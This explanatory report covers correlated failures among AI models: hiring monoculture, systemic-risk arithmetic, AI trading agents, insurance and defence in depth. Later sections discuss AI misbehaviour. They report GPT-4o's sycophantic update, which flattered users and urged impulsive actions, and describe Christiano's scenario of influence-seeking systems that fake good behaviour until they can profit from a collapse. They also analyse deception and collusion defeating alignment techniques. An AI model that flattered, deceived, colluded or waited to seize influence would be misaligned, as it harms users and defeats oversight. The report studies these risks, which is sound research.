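An operator needs questions with known answers to find out how reliable agreement between models is in a particular setting. Suppose a hospital tests two models on questions its pharmacists have already answered, and the models agree on 100 of them. If 12 of the shared answers are wrong, the hospital can estimate that shared answers to similar questions will be wrong about 12% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 20%. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) notes that comparing models with each other doesn't reveal a bias they share,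 so it can't replace the pharmacists' answers.

Judges need the same check, and Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers. No single correction would work for the judge in the example above, because it adds 4 points to one model's score and takes 20 points off another's perfect score.

Known answers are less useful for improving the vote itself. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples at a time to choose among four voting rules, and their method chose a simple majority every time on eight fact-checking datasets. Weighting Kohli's judges by their accuracy barely improved on a simple majority.

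The test questions also have to resemble the ones the models will face. A hospital that tests its models only on common drugs won't learn whether they make the same mistake about a rare one.

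## When many employers use the same screening model

Shared errors work differently in hiring than in a panel of models that votes on one joint decision. Employers who share a model each make their own decisions, and a candidate who takes one job is no longer available for the others. Researchers have studied monoculture more closely in hiring than in any other market, and in 2026 they published records from real employers.

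### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, whereas firms that rank the candidates themselves make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

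Suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate and everyone else is equally ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When a ranking doesn't put this candidate first, it puts them third or lower. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

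| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% if neither does. Two independent judgments both miss that candidate only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The shared algorithm misses 20% of the time, and the second firm can't correct the mistake because it has the same ranking. The firms' combined chance would be highest, at 92%, if only one of them used the algorithm, but the other could then raise its own chance from 36% to 40% by using it too.

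This only happens when the algorithm is moderately better than the firms' own judgments. If it found the outstanding candidate 90% of the time, the firms would do better sharing it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always such an algorithm if the rankings meet two conditions. They call one of these a preference for the first position. Take two independent, equally accurate rankings that put different people first. On average, the person at the top of one ranking must be better than the person in second place on the same ranking:

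E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates in one ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in the other. This condition makes an independent ranking useful to the firm that hires second. A shared ranking always leaves that firm with the second candidate on the list, while an independent one lets it hire its favorite unless its rival has already done so, in which case it hires its second choice.

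The other condition is a preference for weaker competition, meaning that the firm that hires second gets a better person, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, however good the firms' own judgments are, there is some algorithm more accurate than those judgments that both firms would rationally adopt, even though it would leave them with worse hires.

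The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three candidates and one common kind of random error, the firms' hires were about 4% worse. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The conditions also don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In an example with 15 candidates, the second firm did better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

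The loss can be much larger in a big market. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied many firms competing for many applicants who have their own preferences among firms. When the firms judged independently, they collectively hired almost exactly the best people, even if each firm's judgment was poor. An applicant needs only one firm to score them above the hiring bar, and a strong applicant's highest score from many firms will almost always beat a weak applicant's. This holds only if very large errors are rare. According to later work cited by Hedden and Raghavan, if such errors are common, applicants' chances of a job no longer depend on their quality, because the highest scores mostly reflect luck.

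### The exclusion argument

Most critics of monoculture worry more about applicants than about firms. Hedden and Raghavan trace the argument to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, including Deborah Hellman. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Many employers screen applicants with the same model, or with models that share data or other components.
2. These models tend to reject the same people.
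3. Human recruiters rarely look at an application that the model has rejected.
4. Some people therefore get no human consideration from any employer they try.
5. Losing every opportunity harms a person far more than losing one, so it needs a stronger justification than a single rejection does.

Monoculture can cause systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person. Creel and Hellman consider this wrong even if the people rejected don't belong to any particular social group. If one employer's algorithm undervalues someone for a silly reason, they can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every other employer uses it too.

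There is good evidence that employers share vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one company, HireVue, as of May 2023. But a vendor can build a separate model for each client, so employers that share a vendor don't necessarily share a model.

In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues examined whether shared components lead to shared rejections. They introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They hypothesised that sharing components would increase it, but as described earlier, their tests supported this more clearly for training data than for pretrained models. Unexpectedly, on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a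 shared pretrained model. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while the pretrained model had learned from a much wider range of images.

In their text experiments, the number of weights that models shared didn't predict homogenisation well either. One adaptation method left 99.92% of the pretrained model's weights unchanged and another retrained all of them, but both produced about the same homogenisation. We therefore can't infer how often two screening models will reject the same people just from the number of weights the models share.

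The experiments also suggest that ordinary fairness checks could miss the problem. On US census data, the models failed the same individuals more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the researchers found little sign of this when they compared racial groups. An employer could treat every group equally and still reject the same individuals as its competitors.

### Interviews and jobs

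Kim and colleagues used the resume ratings described earlier to simulate a market in which every firm was hiring for the same job description. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had none (0.75²⁰). If all 20 had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%.

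However, random ranking is a poor standard for how much exclusion is acceptable. If all 20 firms judged applicants perfectly and wanted the same qualities, they would also interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable when a resume is a poor fit. The 20% figure shows that using different models doesn't make their rankings independent, but it doesn't measure how many applicants were excluded by mistake.

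Peng and Garg make a more basic objection. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people who go without one is fixed too, whatever algorithms the firms use. Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first. We know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

With a shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. With separate algorithms, there are 36 pairs of rankings (6 × 6). C misses out if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C, which happens in six pairs (2 × 3). C also misses out if Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which happens in another six. C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, so the risk is one in three under both systems.

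Now suppose each firm begins by interviewing only its top-ranked candidate. C gets no interview at this stage if neither firm ranks C first.

| | Shared algorithm | Separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| C gets no first-round interview | 4 of 6 (67%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| C gets no job | 2 of 6 (33%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Sharing an algorithm leaves more people without an interview, as critics say, but their opponents are right that it doesn't leave more people without a job. Two firms that share an algorithm first interview the same person, but only one can hire them, so the other has to move down its list.

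Hedden and Raghavan count jobs rather than interviews as opportunities because they think an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't get hired, though they accept that it can bring practice or confidence. Creel counts being considered by a person as an opportunity in itself. In Creel's view, people whom every algorithm screens out could reasonably object to the system if an alternative that adds little burden would exclude fewer people. Creel suggests adding some randomness to each firm's screening.

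Monoculture does not necessarily raise unemployment, because employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill however they screen candidates. Even the 2022 paper on outcome homogenisation acknowledges that some people must be rejected everywhere when there are more candidates than jobs. But a shared algorithm can affect who those people are. In Peng and Garg's model, shared algorithms are more likely than separate ones to leave out people whom firms would have hired if they had known everyone's true quality. Hedden and Raghavan also note that some searches could fail if many employers pursue the same few candidates, so the number of jobs filled may not be completely fixed.

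A shared algorithm can also be better for the people who do get hired. Anyone it ranks highly gets offers from many firms and can take the one they like best. In a market Kim and colleagues simulated with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same language model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, compared with about seven times under random rankings. This smaller advantage from applying widely helps people who can't apply to many firms.

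The same simulation partly supports the prediction that firms do worse. Kim and colleagues found that the best applicants, as judged by human ratings, were less likely to get a job when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. But firms made their best hires with the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. The latest models were more accurate, which in this case mattered more than diversity.

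The fixed-jobs reply doesn't apply where one person's failure leaves no opening for anyone else, as when every voice assistant misunderstands someone's accent. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an early study of such cases, in which Toups and colleagues examined nine deployed commercial models for text, images and speech on 11 datasets from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, shared outcomes were more common than they would be if the models' failures were independent. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom other models already served well.

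### Records from 156 employers

The 2026 hiring study provides the best evidence so far from real employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in its database. The models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and on average they didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count those applications as rejected because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have read.

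Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applications, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions, but even with those differences taken into account, more people were rejected everywhere than independence predicts, however many positions they had applied to. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

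The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Most of the excess must therefore come from different models that tend to agree.

One likely reason is that the models shared an input. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone played badly because they were ill, every employer they applied to in that period would use the same results, and even quite different models could reject them.

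This also bears on the argument that monoculture deprives people of the chance to improve. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is a caricature, since a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. But for 330 days at a time, pymetrics applicants faced a system that came close to ignoring such changes.

Another possible reason is that some applicants were less suited to the jobs. The independence baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, much as a simple test of correlated errors treats all questions as equally hard. Careful human recruiters working separately would also reject some of the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

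Bommasani and colleagues tried to support the baseline with data from an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. The rate of universal rejection in that experiment was about what independence predicts, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from traits such as race, gender and age. Real applicants differ much more in ability, and we would expect that alone to produce some excess universal rejection even if employers shared no screening system.

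Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with results got recommendations from at least 52 models. But people apply to far fewer kinds of job. When the researchers simulated applications only to jobs that similar applicants had tried, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

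The records also showed racial disparities in some positions that the overall figures hid. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process warrants scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the test. But when positions were checked separately, 10.6% of them failed the test for Black applicants and had a statistically significant disparity. Hedden and Raghavan's claim that monoculture makes discrimination easier to detect is partly right. A single vendor's records made this analysis possible, but someone had to get access to them and check each position.

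The study records recommendations, not who was hired, so it can't settle the dispute over jobs. People whom pymetrics rejected could have found work with employers that didn't use it. To test whether monoculture keeps the same people unemployed, researchers would need to follow applicants across a whole labor market, ideally before and after many employers adopted the same system.

### Lost information and less exploration

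Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion argument but accept two other objections to monoculture. One is that it loses information, as in the example of the outstanding candidate, though they think the loss is often limited in practice. Human recruiters make many of the same mistakes as each other, such as overrating attractive people, and separate algorithms often learn from similar data, so the realistic alternative to monoculture isn't fully independent judgment. Employers can also look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm undervalues. They cite later work showing that, when firms freely choose which rankings to use, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. They add that a shared algorithm could itself combine several others.

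The other objection, which they find perhaps the most compelling, is that a shared algorithm explores too little. Suppose graduates of a small college make excellent employees, but the first few hired happen to do badly. An algorithm that always chooses whoever looks best will stop recommending graduates of that college, so it will never get the data that would correct the mistake. If such bad luck happens 20% of the time, a shared algorithm will stop recommending them 20% of the time. Three algorithms with separate records and independent luck would all stop only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

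Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options. Given enough time, people are more likely to discover the better option if they are split into groups with separate records than if they all share one record. But in that setting everyone can choose the same option, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. Competition forces most firms to hire people lower on the list, which produces some exploration even under monoculture.

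To test whether this is enough, they simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Firms that started with separate information still made better hires than firms that started with the same information, and their combined records identified the best candidates more accurately. The simulation favored separate algorithms by making their starting information completely independent. It also let every firm see how its rivals' hires had turned out, which real employers can rarely do.

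A shared algorithm can also explore by giving extra credit to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that tested this approach on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest estimated quality, because the quality of minority candidates was more uncertain. But employers may be reluctant to pay for such an algorithm. The firm that hires one of these candidates bears the loss if the hire goes badly, while all the vendor's other clients benefit from what the algorithm learns.

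## How a shared flaw becomes a system-wide failure

In a systemic failure, so many systems fail together that a whole market or public service can no longer function. If every employer's model rejects the same applicant, the applicant suffers, but the employers still fill their jobs, so the failure is not systemic. Correlated errors make systemic failure possible, but several other conditions must also hold.

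Suppose several brands of pharmacy software all recommend the wrong dose of a rarely used antibiotic. The flaw threatens the health service only if pharmacies serving a large share of patients rely on that software. Even then, the mistakes would occur a few at a time unless a common trigger, such as a shortage of the usual drug, made many pharmacies look up the antibiotic in the same week. The wrong doses also have to be dispensed at about the same time, which is more likely when a machine dispenses the drug automatically than when a pharmacist, who might notice the error, reads each recommendation first. Finally, the health service must lack the time or spare capacity to recover, for instance because it has too few pharmacists to check every prescription by hand. A slow failure can do as much total harm, but it gives people more chances to notice it.

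Systems can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, one flaw, input or event affects them all. In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next. An incident can involve both.

### What a common cause does to backups

Suppose a hospital runs three systems that check prescriptions, and a dangerous prescription reaches the patient only if all three miss it. Each system misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions. If the misses are independent, all three systems miss the same prescription 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Now suppose half of each system's misses come from one shared cause, such as a warning missing from a drug database that all three use. All three then miss the same 5% of dangerous prescriptions, about 50 times as many as if their misses were independent.

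To get the exact figure, let c be the probability of the shared cause and q the probability that a system fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Each system fails 10% of the time overall, so

c + (1 − c)q = 0.1

and the probability that all n systems fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c at 5%, q is about 5.3%, and three systems fail together 5.01% of the time. The table shows the results for more or fewer systems.

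| Systems | Failures independent | One in ten failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

More backups shrink qⁿ but leave c unchanged, so after the second or third system they add almost no protection. Testing the systems one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one fails 10% of the time in every column.

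### Two faulty updates

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked useful. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the effect of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

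About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of them got the new default within a day or so. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that with so many users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It could do this because it hosted the model and still had the old weights. The change was also obvious enough that users complained within days. ChatGPT was mostly giving advice, so a person usually decided whether to act on a bad answer. The update met the condition of wide use, but it didn't make users do the same thing at the same time, and recovery was quick. However, restoring the old version couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and a subtler flaw might have lasted for months.

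The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what happens when recovery is slow, although it was not directly related to AI, as Cueto notes in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By Microsoft's estimate, the outage hit less than 1% of Windows computers, but these included machines that airlines and hospitals depended on. A product's share of all users can therefore be a poor guide to the damage its failure would do.

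### AI-managed wealth

Financial markets are a natural place to look for systemic failures because traders can act within seconds and affect one another through prices. Shared rules have also led traders to sell together before. In October 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling in that month's crash.

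The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. The Bank of England added in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Neither report shows that this has already happened.

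In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings, to explore when a shared flaw might become a system-wide failure. The simulation uses the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms views about the companies, adjusts its client's portfolio and trades. An automated risk check, independent of those views, also runs every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of agents halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

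The agents' views are far from independent. Kohli gives the average correlation between two clients' agents as

ρ = (1 − h) × [x + (1 − x)H]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from the client's own circumstances, x is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all the models, and H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and x at 0.48. H is 0.66, because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. This makes ρ about 0.49, so the effective number of independent investors is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even if every client used a different provider, the effective number would be only 3.5, because different models tend to produce similar views.

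These figures depend heavily on the assumed value of h. In some tests, Kohli used values as high as 0.9, and 0.9 would raise the effective number to about 12.

In the simulation, concentration matters when one provider's model goes wrong. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic signal for five days, as a corrupted news source might, and measured how far their trades pushed down the market index.

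| Who received the false signal | Share of agents | Largest fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| The largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| The largest consumer chatbot provider | 80% | 1.05% |
| Every provider | 100% | 1.22% |

When every provider received the signal, the fall was almost the same with ten equal providers (1.28%) as with one dominant provider (1.22%). Having more providers therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake, but not from false information that reaches them all.

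Concentration also leads agents to crowd into and out of the same companies, but it doesn't make them sell the whole market. Kohli measured the five-day fall in the index that agents caused in the worst 1% of periods. The fall grew with the share of the market that agents managed, from 0.62% at a 1% share to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It did not grow with concentration. When agents held strong views and managed 5% of the market, the fall was 2.05% if the views were independent and 1.44% if everyone used a single provider.

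Kohli's explanation is that views mostly move money from one company to another, which has little effect on the index. Market-wide selling comes mainly from the risk checks, which respond to the same price movements whichever model the client uses. Traditional automated advisers reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. Agents with identical views that checked risk daily and traded at once caused roughly one and a half to two times as much market-wide selling. The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because Kohli averaged only three random runs.

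A fall can also feed on itself, because selling lowers prices and lower prices trigger more selling. If a 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to lower prices by a further κ%, the total fall is

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

times the original one. A κ of 0.5 would double it. But even in a harsher version of the simulation, in which every agent had a risk check and large sales moved prices more, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, enough to add about 6%. In this market, the damage seems to come mostly from agents selling at the same moment, with only a small cascade afterwards.

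The effect of agents on a crash also depends on how fast the market falls. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper, on top of a 39.7% fall in the 20 companies' shares. In the much slower decline of 2008, the low point was 1.5 percentage points shallower, because agents sold early and started buying again before the market bottomed.

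The result that concentration doesn't drive market-wide selling depends on the separation between views and risk checks. In the simulation, a language model can't change the risk rules. If real agents chose their own rules, or if one company's model had written the rules for many platforms, concentration could synchronise the selling. The simulation also uses equations in place of actual language models, so it doesn't show how today's assistants would behave in a crash.

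It's also unclear how far the condition of simultaneous action holds today. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. An investor who asks a chatbot about a share and thinks it over is much less likely than an automated trading agent to sell at the same moment as everyone else.

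### Losses that arrive together

Insurers have reason to care whether failures are independent, because their business depends on most customers not claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from an AI error in a given year. On average, the insurer will pay $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in only about 0.2% of years. If all the companies share a single flaw, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%.

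Premiums that cover the average loss would be enough in the first case, but in the second they would ruin the insurer unless it had $1 billion available. The insurer also can't tell from a few quiet years which case it is in. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports that insurers find AI risks increasingly difficult to price, and these problems help explain why.

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study that, according to Cueto, distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. An insurer can look for concentration by asking customers which suppliers they use, although the study recommends looking beyond direct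 suppliers. Correlation is harder to detect and may only show up as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at unrelated companies. For example, many employers could face discrimination claims over several years because their different screening models had learned the same bias, without any system going offline.

The study sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. One zone is for limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover. A second is for losses that have an identifiable cause but can affect many companies at once. A third is for errors that are hard to understand or leave liability unclear. The last is for systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine well in advance. A risk can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or improve their controls.

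When many losses could occur at once, an insurer can raise premiums, lower the maximum it will pay, exclude certain events or demand more documentation. The study treats these steps as early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. According to Cueto, an August Reuters report suggests that such steps were still limited, since insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI and were not adding exclusions. For the largest losses, the study suggests government partnerships like the existing ones for terrorism and natural disasters.

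The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The insurance broker Aon also warned of systemic losses that month, according to Visavadia's *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (2026). Such warnings show that the industry takes the problem seriously, but we can't use them to estimate c in the formula above.

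### Correlated automation failure

In the catastrophic version of the argument, so many automated systems could fail together that people would never regain control. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure" in 2019. In his scenario, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, and these behave well at first because that is the best way to gain more of it. Society gives them more and more work, until it depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. From then on, the systems may gain more from a catastrophe than from cooperating.

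A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off the collapse. Some systems would malfunction, and the disruption would put others in situations unlike any in their training, causing those to fail too. Christiano was describing what failure might look like, but thought people would more likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

Two AI models with different ancestors and nothing in common except an incentive could turn against people at the same moment if each had been waiting for the same opportunity. Researchers measure correlated errors by comparing models' wrong answers on ordinary tests, which might reveal nothing about this risk.

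Critics question whether AI systems would have an incentive to bring about a collapse, since the most influential systems would have the most to lose and might police one another. They compare the scenario to every national leader launching a coup at the same time. The world might never recover from that, but it is unlikely because the leaders would need some way to coordinate. Defenders reply that such failures can happen without much coordination, as in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves as central authority broke down. They add that systems might act early if they expected people to take their influence away later.

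*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on systems seeking influence. The argument concerns networks of AI agents that interact directly. If most of the agents come from a few similar models, they may share weaknesses, and errors can also spread from agent to agent. A shared cause could therefore start a cascade in which each agent is vulnerable to the same mistake as the last.

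Together, these arguments for a catastrophe rest on premises with very different amounts of support.

| Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Many users depend on a few models | Good evidence for chatbots, much less for essential services |
| Different models make the same errors | Good evidence from tests, but researchers dispute how much is due to question difficulty |
| One event can make many systems fail at once | Real cases involving one company's product; simulations for models from different companies |
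| People can't step in quickly enough | CrowdStrike shows that repairs can be slow, but people did recover |
| Some systems seek influence and wait for an opportunity | Mostly conjecture about future systems |
| Society can't recover | Conjecture |

The premises aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were would be a mistake. For instance, rapid adoption would increase dependence on a few models and leave fewer people able to do the work by hand. An attacker could deliberately trigger the failure, since attacks that work on one model sometimes work on others. But ordinary systemic failures require only the first four premises, and even a temporary failure of payments or hospital software would be serious.

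### Whether safety techniques share failures

Developers try to reduce the risk of catastrophe by using several safety techniques at once, so that one can work when another fails. Common causes of failure can undermine this approach, called defence in depth, as they can any set of backups. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is much safer. The table of backups above adds an intermediate case, in which one in ten of each technique's failures has a shared cause. All ten then fail together about 1% of the time, so they are no better than the single technique.

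Dung and Mai then ask which conditions could defeat seven alignment techniques, methods intended to make AI systems behave as people want:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF) reward a model for answers that people or other models prefer.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.
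- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from their combined work.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
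|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
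| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behavior in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, largely because they all adjust a pretrained model using feedback or supervision. Combining them may therefore add little protection. The weaknesses of debate and representation engineering overlap less. According to the table, only the last condition could clearly cause both to fail, although nobody has shown that debate works when training a leading model.

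Dung and Mai base these judgments on theoretical analysis, which they call exploratory and uncertain. Some of the judgments are also inconsistent. In their table, they list iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in their discussion of the technique, they write that it may be prone to both. If the discussion is right, only debate and Scientist AI would withstand models that learn early to fake good behavior.

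We also can't infer from a shared weakness how often two techniques would fail together. The condition might be rare, or each technique might usually work despite it. Conversely, a technique that isn't affected by a condition doesn't necessarily protect against it. RLHF avoids collusion between the model and an AI judge because it has no AI judge, but that doesn't stop models from colluding after deployment. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which could catch failures that all seven techniques miss.

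Experiments could replace some of these judgments with measurements. Researchers could train copies of one model with different techniques, give them the same difficult tests and count how often they fail the same ones. This should work reasonably well for cases where narrow training causes wider misbehavior, since researchers can already produce that effect on purpose. It would be much harder for deception, because a model that successfully faked good behavior would pass the tests.

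## Whether diversity among deployed models improves safety

The obvious remedy for shared flaws is to use more varied models. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The main danger is that many models fail together.
2. Different models fail more independently than copies of one model do.
3. Operators can get that independence from the models available to them.
4. Variety costs less safety than the independence brings.

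One premise can be false while another is true. For example, a hospital might find models that fail independently but are so inaccurate that its patients would be safer with a single accurate model.

### Redundancy and exposure

Whether joint failure is the main danger depends on how many models have to fail before someone gets hurt. Suppose five products each run on a different model, and each model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.001% chance that all five models have one (0.1⁵) and a 41% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five products run on the same model, both chances are 10%. The table adds a case in which half of each model's risk comes from a cause that affects all five.

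| | One shared model | Five models, half of the risk shared | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five products flawed | 10% | 5% | 0.001% |
| At least three flawed | 10% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| At least one flawed | 10% | 27.5% | 41% |
| Expected share flawed | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Diversity among deployed models makes it much less likely that every product is flawed and much more likely that at least one is. It doesn't change the expected share of flawed products.

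Variety among models helps when only one of them needs to work. If a hospital runs every prescription past five models and any of them can block it, only one has to catch an error. A town with five pharmacies also needs only one working model, if patients can go elsewhere when a pharmacy has to switch off its software.

Diversity reduces safety when a single flawed model is enough to cause harm. Someone looking for instructions to make a weapon can try each model and needs only one that will help. A chain of software agents also fails if any agent makes a mistake that the others don't correct.

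If five chatbots each give health advice to a fifth of the population and nobody consults more than one, variety among the models changes only how the harm is spread. Errors are more frequent than if everyone used the same model, but each one affects fewer people. This helps if the health service could treat a fifth of the patients at once but not all of them.

When any one of a hospital's five models can block a prescription, making their errors more independent helps them catch more dangerous prescriptions but also delays more patients. If each model wrongly blocks 2% of safe prescriptions, and they do so independently, together they will block 9.6% of them.

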